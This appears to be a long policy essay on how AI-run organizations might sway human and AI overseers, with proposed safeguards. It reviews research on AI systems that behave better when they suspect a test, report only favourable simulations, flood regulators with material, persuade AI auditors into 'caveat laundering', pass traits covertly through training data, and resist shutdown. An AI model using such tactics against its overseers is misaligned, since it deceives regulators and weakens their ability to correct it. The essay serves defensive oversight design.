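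The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found 81% accurate, but when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Lying did not seem to make the models persuasive, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Similarly, if an AI-run bank rewarded its agents for satisfying examiners, the agents could end up giving examiners false information without anyone having decided to deceive them.

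#### What happens when the AI has to slow down

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more.

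The debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions of coaching against the AI that had beaten them, but it still beat them. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it does not show which matters more.

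The people being persuaded were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how many of the persuader's claims were false.

Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would reassure voters more than shareholders, because if an auditor signs the accounts the day after a persuasive conversation, they stay signed after the effect fades.

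#### Do these results apply to overseers?

An examiner deciding whether a bank has valued its loans properly is in a different position from someone paid a small fee to chat about tax policy. The examiner knows the subject, can ask for the loan files, shares the decision with colleagues and knows that the bank wants a good rating.

There is some evidence on two of these differences. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little, so knowledge helped only modestly. Awareness of the speaker's motives may help more. Participants in the contest did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI system. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before the conversation, and in one of its studies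 some participants were also told about the particular motives of the model they were about to talk to. Even a brief warning gave some protection. Examiners start with a similar warning, but its effect may fade over months of helpful emails.

The topics and participants studied are another obstacle. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research dealt mainly with public policy and with people in the US and UK. It adds finance and health, and participants in India, but its participants were not professionals checking an organization's work.

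Changing an overseer's opinion may also not change what the overseer does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions after talking to an AI model. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But supplying facts about the issue, the best way to change opinions, was the worst of eight ways to get people to act. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If examiners behave similarly, the easiest to influence would be those already inclined to close the file. They may behave differently, though, because signing a petition has few consequences for the signer, while an examiner who approves a failing bank may have to explain the decision to a legislature.

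The closest evidence on experts comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with citations, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI system's help.

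When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already wavering may have rated them generously. The system was also meant to help, not to win an argument. But an organization under review can attach a document to nearly everything it claims, so even a careful examiner who checks the citations could be led to abandon a correct judgment. An examiner is safer looking for a document that the bank did not choose, such as the borrower's own tax return.

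The result on length and speed suggests that an overseer could take the simple precaution of putting its questions in writing and capping the length of the replies. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, which also supports this precaution. The cap should apply only to argument, since an examiner still needs the full records.

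### Choosing what the overseer sees

Records also have weaknesses, because the organization usually creates them. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the manufacturer must choose one test in advance and report the result. Without that commitment, it can run a test many times and submit only the best result, and the submission will still be true.

Suppose 30% of products are safe. A safe product passes a given test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time by luck. Each attempt is independent. The manufacturer reports a pass if it gets at least one.

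| Tests run | Chance that an unsafe product passes at least once | Chance that a product with a reported pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 79% |
| 5 | 41% | 51% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

After 20 attempts, a reported pass gives the regulator almost no new information, but a regulator that believes there was one attempt will think the product is 79% likely to be safe. Human firms can also repeat a test and report only a pass, but 20 rounds of testing take money and staff, and someone may object. If the test is a computer simulation of how a loan portfolio would survive a recession, an AI agent could run 20 versions in a morning. It could easily do so innocently, by adjusting the assumptions until the result "looks right". The remedy is for the overseer to require firms to register each test before running it and to keep every result, preferably on a computer that the firm does not control.

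An organization can also avoid creating a record. Managers have long done this by phoning instead of emailing, but the people on the call remember it, and an investigator can interview them separately. If two AI agents discuss a bad loan in messages that the system deletes overnight, there may be no witness. But an agent's messages are easy to keep. A rule requiring an AI-run bank to store all of them for seven years would give examiners a fuller account of its decisions than they have ever had from a bank run by people, though they would need help to read it.

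#### Systems that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent AI models often suspect they are being tested. This weakens any inspection that relies on watching a system do an assigned task, because the system may behave better than it otherwise would.

A restaurant that expects an inspector on Tuesday cleans its kitchen on Monday. It has to know the date, the manager has to give orders, and any cook can tell the inspector what the kitchen looked like last week. An unannounced visit, like the back-checks in Gujarat, prevents this preparation. An AI system doesn't need a date, because it can judge whether a request looks like a test. Nobody has to give an order either, so an investigator may find neither an instruction nor a witness.

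An inspector can need far more tests when the agents being inspected recognize them. Suppose the agents of an AI-run lender break a lending rule in 10% of ordinary cases, but recognize 90% of the inspector's fake applications and follow the rule whenever they do. The inspector will then see a violation in only 1% of the tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the inspector needs 299 fake applications, compared with 29 if the agents recognized none.

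A system that suspects it is being tested may follow the rules only for that reason, or it may follow them anyway, and an inspector who sees only the test cannot tell which. Examining finished cases is better. An agent that approved a loan in March could not have known that an inspector would pull that file in November. If it treated every loan as one that an inspector might pull, it would have to follow the rule every time, which is what the inspector wants.

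### Burying the overseer in material

Finished files are only useful if the inspector can find the right ones. Suppose ten documents would reveal a problem and an inspector has time to read 500. If the company hands over 5,000 documents, an inspector choosing at random has a 65% chance of reading at least one of the ten. If it hands over 50,000, the chance falls to about 10%, even though the company has concealed nothing and has arguably been very cooperative.

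US rulemaking encourages the "information capture" that Wendy Wagner described. Agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. A company that wants to be able to challenge a rule in court therefore has good reason to raise every point it can think of, and little reason to be brief.

Identical letters are much less work for an agency than varied ones, because software can group them and one official can answer them all. AI can remove this shortcut by giving every letter different wording and a slightly different argument. Suppose a consultant charges $5,000 for a 30-page technical submission. Two hundred would cost $1 million, which only a very determined company would spend, but an AI-run company might produce them for a few hundred dollars.

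#### Comment campaigns that used AI

The best-documented campaign targeted the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in Southern California. In June 2025 its board considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments opposed the rules, and Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* quotes the agency's spokesperson calling the number unusually high. According to a Los Angeles Times report republished by GovTech, public records and agency staff confirm that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant has taken credit for the campaign. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

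The agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders. At least three said they had not written the message and knew nothing about it, according to EcoVote's *Advocates call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate*, a statement from campaigners who supported the rules. Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't establish how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. Some people may well have agreed to send a message that software wrote for them. Planning Magazine is more cautious about the software's role, writing that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. We also can't know how the board would have voted without the emails.

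A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a group that received money from the oil company Chevron has been accused of using AI to fight a rule on gas water heaters. Regulators recommended delaying the rule, which would eventually affect 2.8 million homes, and the group claimed victory.

These campaigns seem to work by changing what officials believe about public opinion, which matters a great deal to a board that wants public support. They would have less effect on a bank examiner, whose decisions do not depend on how many letters arrive.

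Long submissions can affect any overseer that has to read them. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals when public bodies refuse requests for environmental information. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) describes how staff struggled with long AI-written submissions full of errors and irrelevant references. One official wrote that some appeals were so lengthy that "you are at risk of missing something". The office now accepts appeals only by post or through an online form with a word limit.

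Officials saw the weaknesses of this response. People can paste AI text into a form, and those who find websites difficult may need another way to appeal. The office charges €50 for each appeal, which would discourage a member of the public from filing hundreds but would hardly deter a company. The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of automated appeals. The senders were apparently ordinary people using AI to help them write, so the office lost capacity even though nobody was trying to overwhelm it.

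Someone can fake a large volume of public comments without writing them. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that anyone commenting on a US federal rule could attach a file and state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website would add that number to its public count. When they tried it, the count for one proposal rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had received about 164,000. The agency that runs the site stopped asking for this number in September 2026. No AI was involved, but an AI agent told to demonstrate public support might well find such a loophole and see nothing wrong with using it.

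#### Evidence that comments are a weak channel

US law gives agencies a partial defense against high comment volume. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who had to answer comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require an agency to consider how many comments it receives, only the substance of each distinct argument.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. They removed short comments and mass campaigns, then counted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organizations, though they should have cited many if they were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses,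 and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means to information capture.

The finding is useful, but it only partly answers Wagner. Comparing comments of equal length is the right way to find out who supports their claims best, but it leaves out length, which is a large part of the burden. A 200-page comment with no citations can take longer to read than a short one with fifty. The study also doesn't measure what regulators did with the comments. Earlier research it cites found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules, and that former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, so an AI-run company that knew this would send fewer form letters and more comments of that kind.

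The researchers removed mass campaigns by looking for comments with nearly identical text. That works for letters that people copy and paste, but it would miss 10,000 letters that an AI system had written separately. An agency that relied on the same method would miss them too.

### What AI companies run by people already do

Organizations run by people can also use information this way. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how the AI industry influences US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering discussion toward some problems and away from others. Nine mentioned "information management", which includes sharing information selectively, withholding it or providing misleading information. The interviewees could describe only what they had seen or heard about,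 and none of them spoke for the industry.

Wei and colleagues also define "information overload", in which companies send officials so much similar material that the officials struggle to process it. It was not among the six channels the experts named most often. In 2024 the experts seem to have worried more about what companies chose to tell officials than about how much.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 ways of capturing regulation and found 249 instances. Attempts to shape public discussion and knowledge were among the most common, and the most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation.

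Those counts describe news coverage, and the researchers write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The counts also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they identified no mechanism in common until they discussed it.

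Both studies support the modest claim that companies run by people already select and frame what regulators see. An AI-run company could do the same for far less money and with every official at once. A company run by people may have five employees who can explain its risk models to a regulator, and they can attend a limited number of meetings. An AI-run company could give each of 300 officials a patient expert that answered within a second. That speed was part of the reason the AI was persuasive in the contest with the debaters.

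### The rules that come closest

No general rule stops an organization from being persuasive, and one would be a bad idea because overseers need to hear good arguments. But four kinds of rule limit how organizations may communicate with officials or what they may withhold.

#### Private contacts

In formal US proceedings, where an agency decides on the basis of a hearing record, 5 U.S.C. 557(d) bars any interested person outside the agency from privately contacting the decision-makers about the merits. The agency must put any such message on the public record, and the offending party may lose the case. A corporation counts as a person under this law, so a message from its AI agent should count as the corporation's.

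The rule is a good defense against persuasion when there is an opponent, because it lets the opponent see an argument and answer it. But most rulemaking and bank supervision do not use formal hearings of this kind, and bank examiners work through private contact with the bank. The rule also allows requests for progress reports, which are harmless individually, but an agent could send one every day.

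#### Lobbying registers

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act depends on a human speaker more clearly than the other rules do. It defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client employs or retains for pay, who makes more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of the time worked for that client over three months on lobbying. An AI agent is not an individual, receives no pay and has no working hours to divide. A company has to register its own lobbying only if it employs a lobbyist, so it could send senior officials thousands of letters without registering if AI agents wrote them all.

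The European Union's Transparency Register uses a wider definition that includes any "natural or legal person" trying to influence policy, so it covers a company whether people or AI write its letters. But the details companies must report include how many people work on lobbying, measured in full-time posts. An AI-run company could truthfully report half a post while sending more messages than a firm with 50 lobbyists, so the number of messages would be more informative than the number of posts.

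Neither register would help an examiner or an auditor much. The US law covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials, and exempts comments a company files in a public proceeding.

#### Duties of candor

Duties of candor require an organization to tell its overseer the truth, or to volunteer what the overseer would want to know. They are the best answer to selective evidence, but they vary in how much they depend on somebody's state of mind.

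The US law on false statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to the federal government or conceal a material fact from it by a trick or scheme. If an agent ran 20 simulations and reported only the best one, a prosecutor would have the same difficulty as with bribery, because there may be no person who knew about the other 19.

British company law handles this better. When a company is audited, each director must state that, as far as they know, the auditor has all the relevant information. They must also have taken every step a director ought to take to find out. A director of an AI-run company could honestly be unaware of the other 19 simulations, but it would be harder to argue that they didn't need to ask how many had been run.

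The UK's Financial Conduct Authority goes further and places the duty on the firm. Its Principle 11 requires a firm to deal with regulators "in an open and cooperative way" and to disclose anything they would reasonably expect to be told. A breach does not require a human speaker or a guilty mind. A regulator would probably expect to hear about an unfavorable simulation that the firm's agents discarded, but it has to discover the omission before it can enforce the duty. A firm could also disclose so much that the regulator misses the one result that matters. The authority could reduce that risk by requiring a short summary of the results least favorable to the firm, with a named director responsible for it.

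#### Surprise inspections

Rules on surprise inspections are meant to keep the date secret. Under US workplace safety law, anyone who gives advance notice of an inspection without permission can go to prison for up to six months. The law is aimed at an official who tips off a friend at the factory. It does not cover a system that infers from an odd request that an inspector probably sent it, because nobody gave notice.

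Surprise is still valuable when inspectors want records. The European Commission's competition inspectors can arrive unannounced, copy files and seal rooms. At an AI-run company, sealing a room would do little to protect the files if the agents could change them from another country. The inspectors would have to secure the records before the agents learned of the inspection, for example by getting a copy from the company that stores the backups.

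The inspectors may also ask any representative or member of staff to explain a document on the spot. This is often the most useful part of a raid because people who have had no time to agree on a story may contradict one another. If the company has six employees and none of them made the decision, the inspectors will have to question its agents, which may give the same fluent explanation every time. The inspectors could still ask the agents for an explanation both before and after showing them which documents have been taken, and compare the two explanations with the messages the agents exchanged when making the decision.

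| Rule | Does it assume a human speaker? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on private contacts in formal proceedings | No, a corporation is covered | Anything on the record, and most ordinary supervision |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Yes, a paid individual | Letters that AI agents write |
| EU Transparency Register | No, but it counts staff | A huge number of messages from a tiny staff |
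| US law on false statements | In practice, someone who knew | A misleading selection that no person knew about |
| UK directors' statement to auditors | Yes, but directors must make inquiries | Whatever a reasonable inquiry would miss |
| UK Principle 11 for financial firms | No, the firm has the duty | Omissions nobody discovers, and excessive disclosure |
| US ban on warning of safety inspections | Yes, someone who gives the warning | A system that recognizes the inspection by itself |

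## Overseers that are AI systems

An overseer can itself be an AI system that reads an organization's files and reaches the verdict, rather than a tool that human examiners consult. Most insulation rules may still be needed even though such a system has no career, salary or friends, because people choose it, pay for it and configure it, and an organization under review can influence those people in the usual ways.

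When an AI system replaces a human examiner, the same parties can try to influence the overseer and can offer the same things, but different offers work because the overseer has different goals. The traces of influence that a rule relies on then come mostly from the people around the system.

| Channel | Effect on the AI overseer | Whom the channel still reaches | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future employment | None, since it cannot take a job | The engineer who configures it | Payroll records |
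| Familiarity | Little, if each review starts without memory of earlier ones | Staff who read its reports and settle disputes | Messages and meeting records |
| Fees | None directly | The firm that runs it and wants the contract renewed | Invoices |
| Budgets | It reviews fewer files, or a weaker model replaces it | Managers who decide what to skip | Published budgets |
| Removal | A more lenient model may replace it | Officials who chose the strict model | Purchasing records |

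A threat of removal might affect an AI overseer too, since some models have resisted being shut down in experiments. But an organization that can choose its own overseer doesn't need to make threats. An AI-run bank could give five AI auditors the same 1,000 loan files in an afternoon and hire the one that raised the fewest objections. No human audit firm would do a full trial audit for free. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would prevent the bank from choosing this way.

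The old rules do not cover the engineers who configure AI overseers. Suppose an engineer at a bank regulator sets how serious a defect must be before the system flags a loan. A small change to that setting could help 50 banks at once, and any of them could offer the engineer a job. The senior-examiner rule would not apply, because the engineer does not lead the examination of any bank. The regulator could extend the cooling-off period to people who configure its systems, and record every change in a log they cannot edit.

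### Pressure without an argument

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested whether rank and job prospects affect AI systems that do audit work. Twelve model configurations, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team's estimate was about $1.95 million. Each model gave its own estimate, then was told that someone considered it too high or too low, with no reason or evidence. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief.

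Wang found that, compared with irrelevant remarks of similar length, hints about career opportunities made the models move less toward the challenger's view and raised the share of answers that named a threat to independence by 59 percentage points. In some messages the finance chief admired the auditor's work and mentioned that the company would soon be recruiting, and in others the partner hinted at a promotion. Praise may explain some of the resistance, because an earlier filler remark that approved of the auditor's files also made the models less willing to move.

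Disagreement alone from the finance chief also mostly failed. No version of GPT-6, Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet lowered its estimate toward the company's figure in any trial, although the smaller Claude Haiku did so in about a third of its trials.

The partner shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 configurations, and the colleague and the outside reviewer each did so in seven. GPT-6 and Claude Opus moved only toward a more cautious figure, but several other models moved in either direction.

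Insulation rules for people still matter when an AI system does the audit, because a client who sways the partner with the prospect of fees can change the system's estimate through the partner's opinion. Wang found that models usually justified a new figure from the case materials and mentioned whoever had challenged the old one in only a minority of answers. The audit file would then seem to contain two independent judgments when it contained only one. An AI-run client could also pose as a colleague or an outside reviewer, so an AI auditor needs a reliable way to verify who sent a message.

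Wang did not test human auditors on the same cases, and each model faced only one unsupported challenge. A real client would give reasons.

### When the audited system argues back

A May 2026 experiment allowed the audited system to give them. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 cases in which one AI system made a decision and another audited it. The cases concerned procurement, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures about an AI model's weaknesses. In every case there was some evidence for the decision, but not enough to satisfy the policy. The test had five steps:

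1. The audited system submitted its decision and the evidence for it.
2. The auditor gave a private first verdict.
3. In most versions of the test, the audited system replied.
4. The auditor gave a final verdict.
5. A scorer checked whether the reply contained new admissible evidence and whether the final verdict was justified.

In one disclosure case, a model had passed its overall test but did worse on support for small businesses. Under the policy, that weakness mattered unless someone had disclosed it or approved a remedy. The auditor correctly objected, and the audited system conceded that its evidence was incomplete. But it argued that approval with a disclosure was reasonable and that later testing could deal with the rest.

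The main measure counted cases in which the auditor first objected, received no new evidence, and then found the decision compliant, with or without caveats.

| Version of the test | False compliance |
|---|---|
| No reply | 0 of 25 cases |
| Reply | About 12% |
| Reply, after a reminder to the auditor to stay independent | 4% |

The reminder was for the auditor to accept legitimate clarification but not to treat confidence, urgency or a polished explanation as evidence. The remaining failures were all in the disclosure cases, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning. The audited system could then tailor its reply to the exact point the auditor had left unresolved.

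These samples are small. An auditor that wrongly approved 10% of cases would still have about a 7% chance of making no errors in 25. In groups of that size, 12% would be three cases and 4% would be one, so the apparent benefit of the reminder could easily be due to chance. No human auditors judged the same cases, so the experiment can't show whether AI auditors give in more easily than people do. The cases were also deliberately borderline, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

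A much larger study, *Jagged Judges* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Meta challenged the verdicts of nine leading models on tasks such as identifying toxic posts and unsafe answers. Verdicts changed 2% to 9% of the time when the researchers only repeated a question or made trivial changes to it, and 25% to 71% of the time when they used scripted objections. Another AI system, which adapted its arguments over ten messages, changed 62% to 91% of verdicts, and about 70% of those changes were away from the correct answer. This study also used mostly borderline cases and had no human comparison, but the AI persuader was just as effective on an ordinary sample from one of the datasets. The models in Wang's experiment probably resisted so firmly because the finance chief offered no argument.

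Strange Loop Canon calls the failure in the May experiment "caveat laundering", in which an unmet requirement becomes a caveat that sounds careful but works as permission. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI judges that had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When they gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, they had often listed the contrary evidence themselves. A supervisor therefore has to check not only whether an AI auditor's report mentions a problem, but also whether the verdict follows from what the report mentions.

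### Favoritism and shared mistakes

An AI-run company and its AI overseer may use the same model, or two models from the same series. The overseer might then favor the company's work without anyone having tried to influence it.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favor answers from their own model family, using four families of freely available models. Judges from each family chose between pairs of answers, and no model judged its own answers. A judge may prefer its family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was positive in all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Much of this favoritism seems to come from familiarity, because judges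 tended to favor text that was easy for them to predict.

Other studies disagree about which model families show this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports slight favoritism in Gemma and Llama, while Qwen was harsher on its own family. A bias of a few points would rarely change a clear verdict, but in a borderline case an AI-run company could gain by drafting its report with the model its overseer uses.

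Shared mistakes are probably the greater danger. If a company's model overvalues half-built offices, an overseer's model that makes the same mistake will approve the valuations.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the group provides about as much independent evidence as this number of judges:

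*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The errors of ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

A second opinion from an AI system can therefore add much less than it seems to. Suppose two AI reviewers each misjudge 8% of files. If their errors were independent, the second would repeat 8% of the first one's mistakes, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would repeat about 60%.

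Choosing leading models from different developers did not make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that these models' errors were about as correlated as those of Google's Gemini models with one another. The errors of leading models and small open models were much less correlated, at 0.07, but a mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models.

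Earlier research suggested a larger role for the developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same company share more errors. That paper and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models' errors also correlate with those of a different kind of AI judge.

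### Traits passed on through training data

An overseer may train its own review model, and whoever supplies the training data could influence how that model behaves. Reading the data may not reveal that influence.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although its training data contained no words. When the numbers came instead from a model that behaved badly, the copy gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate in comparison models.

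Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when both models started from the same base model or a closely matched one. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead, and it usually faded when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

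But a model may still have a trait that no longer shows in its answers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of models, each on numbers from the one before. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the original model to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet measurements inside the models still detected the trait. An overseer that tested its model under one set of instructions could miss a trait that appears under another.

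The newest replication, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (October 2026), reports transmission in all eight new training tasks it tried, though the strength varied between animals. It also offers a method for detecting and preventing the transfer. Filtering by content is not enough, since *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits passed through faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicted the trait.

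Using an unrelated base model gives good but uncertain protection. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two different models, but Vo and colleagues cite research in which ordinary text carried a trait between different architectures.

None of these studies tested whether leniency toward a particular organization can be passed on this way. But if an AI-run bank gave its regulator 50,000 practice loan files written by the bank's own model, an inspector could read every file and find nothing wrong. The regulator would be safer if it recorded which model wrote each training example and refused examples from models used by the banks it oversees.

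### Possible substitutes for insulation rules

#### A reviewer from another model family

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, did no better than Claude. Song's records of the Claude reviews lack the model's original output, which makes the comparison harder to verify.

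A reviewer from another model family should reduce favoritism and the risk of inherited traits. It offers less protection against mistakes that all the leading models make. Catching those requires a follow-up check that doesn't rely on a model, such as a visit to the building that secures a loan.

#### Limits on what the audited system may say

How an argument is presented can affect whether an AI overseer accepts it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took questions on which models disagreed and showed each model a rival's answer and reasoning. On average, the eight models adopted the rival answer 56% of the time when it came as a user's reply and 44% of the time when they saw it side by side with their own. The models are now old, but it is easy to guard against this effect by having a fresh session give the final verdict after receiving the auditor's objection and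 the organization's reply together. Submitted material can also contain hidden instructions to an AI reviewer, so the reviewer should treat all of it as evidence and not follow any instructions in it.

A further step is to hide from the overseer who is speaking. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) cannot see the debaters' personas, so that its verdict depends on their arguments. This would stop a partner's rank from swaying an AI auditor, but it could also help the client. The models in Wang's experiment seem to have resisted the finance chief partly because they knew who was objecting.

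Banning all replies would be safer still, judging by the 0 of 25 in the May experiment, but auditors make mistakes that a reply can correct. Kim and Khashabi's models accepted a rival answer in 66% of cases where they had been wrong and 45% where they had been right, so the challenges improved their accuracy overall. The Meta researchers found that challenges reduced accuracy, probably because their persuader argued against every verdict, including correct ones. An organization under review is more like that persuader, since it has a reason to contest every unfavorable finding.

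#### A verdict that changes only on new evidence

Strange Loop Canon suggests a rule for cases where the auditor objects that a requirement lacks support. The final verdict may become compliant only if the organization supplies admissible evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor explicitly drops the requirement and explains why. Wang proposes a similar instruction, under which an AI auditor would treat any challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but has not tested it. Such a rule need not stop auditors from revising their findings. In Wang's experiment, most models accepted a substantial part of the company's position when the file included supporting documents.

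The May experiment's author objects that the rule is too strict. Its drafters must foresee what will count as evidence, and sound reasoning about the same facts can also justify a different verdict. Suppose an auditor finds that a bank has lent one borrower $12 million, above a limit of $10 million. The bank points out that the auditor counted a $4 million loan twice. Both entries were already in the file, so the reply contains no new evidence, and it gives the auditor no reason to drop the limit. Read literally, the rule would require the auditor to keep a verdict that is clearly wrong.

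A less rigid version would let reasoning change a verdict but send every such change to a second reviewer, which would start a fresh session with the original file and a short, neutral statement of the argument. It could confirm the double-counted loan at once, but a promise of later testing would have to persuade it without the friendly exchange that came with the promise. If an auditor reversed 12% of 1,000 verdicts without new evidence, the second reviewer would have 120 files to check, which is little work for an AI system. The two reviewers may make the same mistakes, so people would still need to check a sample of the reversals that both approved.

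## Independence rules for those who audit AI developers

Most rules for auditors, examiners and inspectors date from before anyone audited an AI developer. Legislators and researchers have since written independence conditions for those audits. If any rules cover slanted software, selective evidence or persuasion by machines, these should. People still run AI developers, but the developers' models already do some of the work an auditor would check, so these newer channels of influence may well appear there first.

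Four texts contain fairly detailed conditions: an EU code, an Illinois law, a New York bill and a proposal by researchers.

### The EU code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Safety & Security Chapter* of its code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025). The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. In a statement printed with the chapter, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they expected those duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

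Developers who sign must normally have "independent external" evaluators test a new model, as well as testing it themselves. An evaluator is independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and is otherwise free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions.

Financial dependence includes heavy reliance on fees, though the code sets no percentage. Management dependence includes taking orders from the developer. Operational dependence could cover reliance on supplied software. Suppose an evaluation firm uses Claude to write its tests and read the results, and would have to stop work if Anthropic withdrew the model. On an ordinary reading, that firm depends operationally on Anthropic, even if it pays full price, and so would not be independent enough to evaluate Anthropic.

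Every evaluator depends on the developer for the model it tests, and the code itself requires developers to provide access and computing power. Yet the code does not define operational dependence. A sensible rule would let evaluators test the developer's model but not use it to judge the results.

The code says evaluators should receive, where appropriate, the model's raw outputs and written reasoning, past test results, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyze evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. This makes it harder for a developer to learn the test questions and train the next model to pass.

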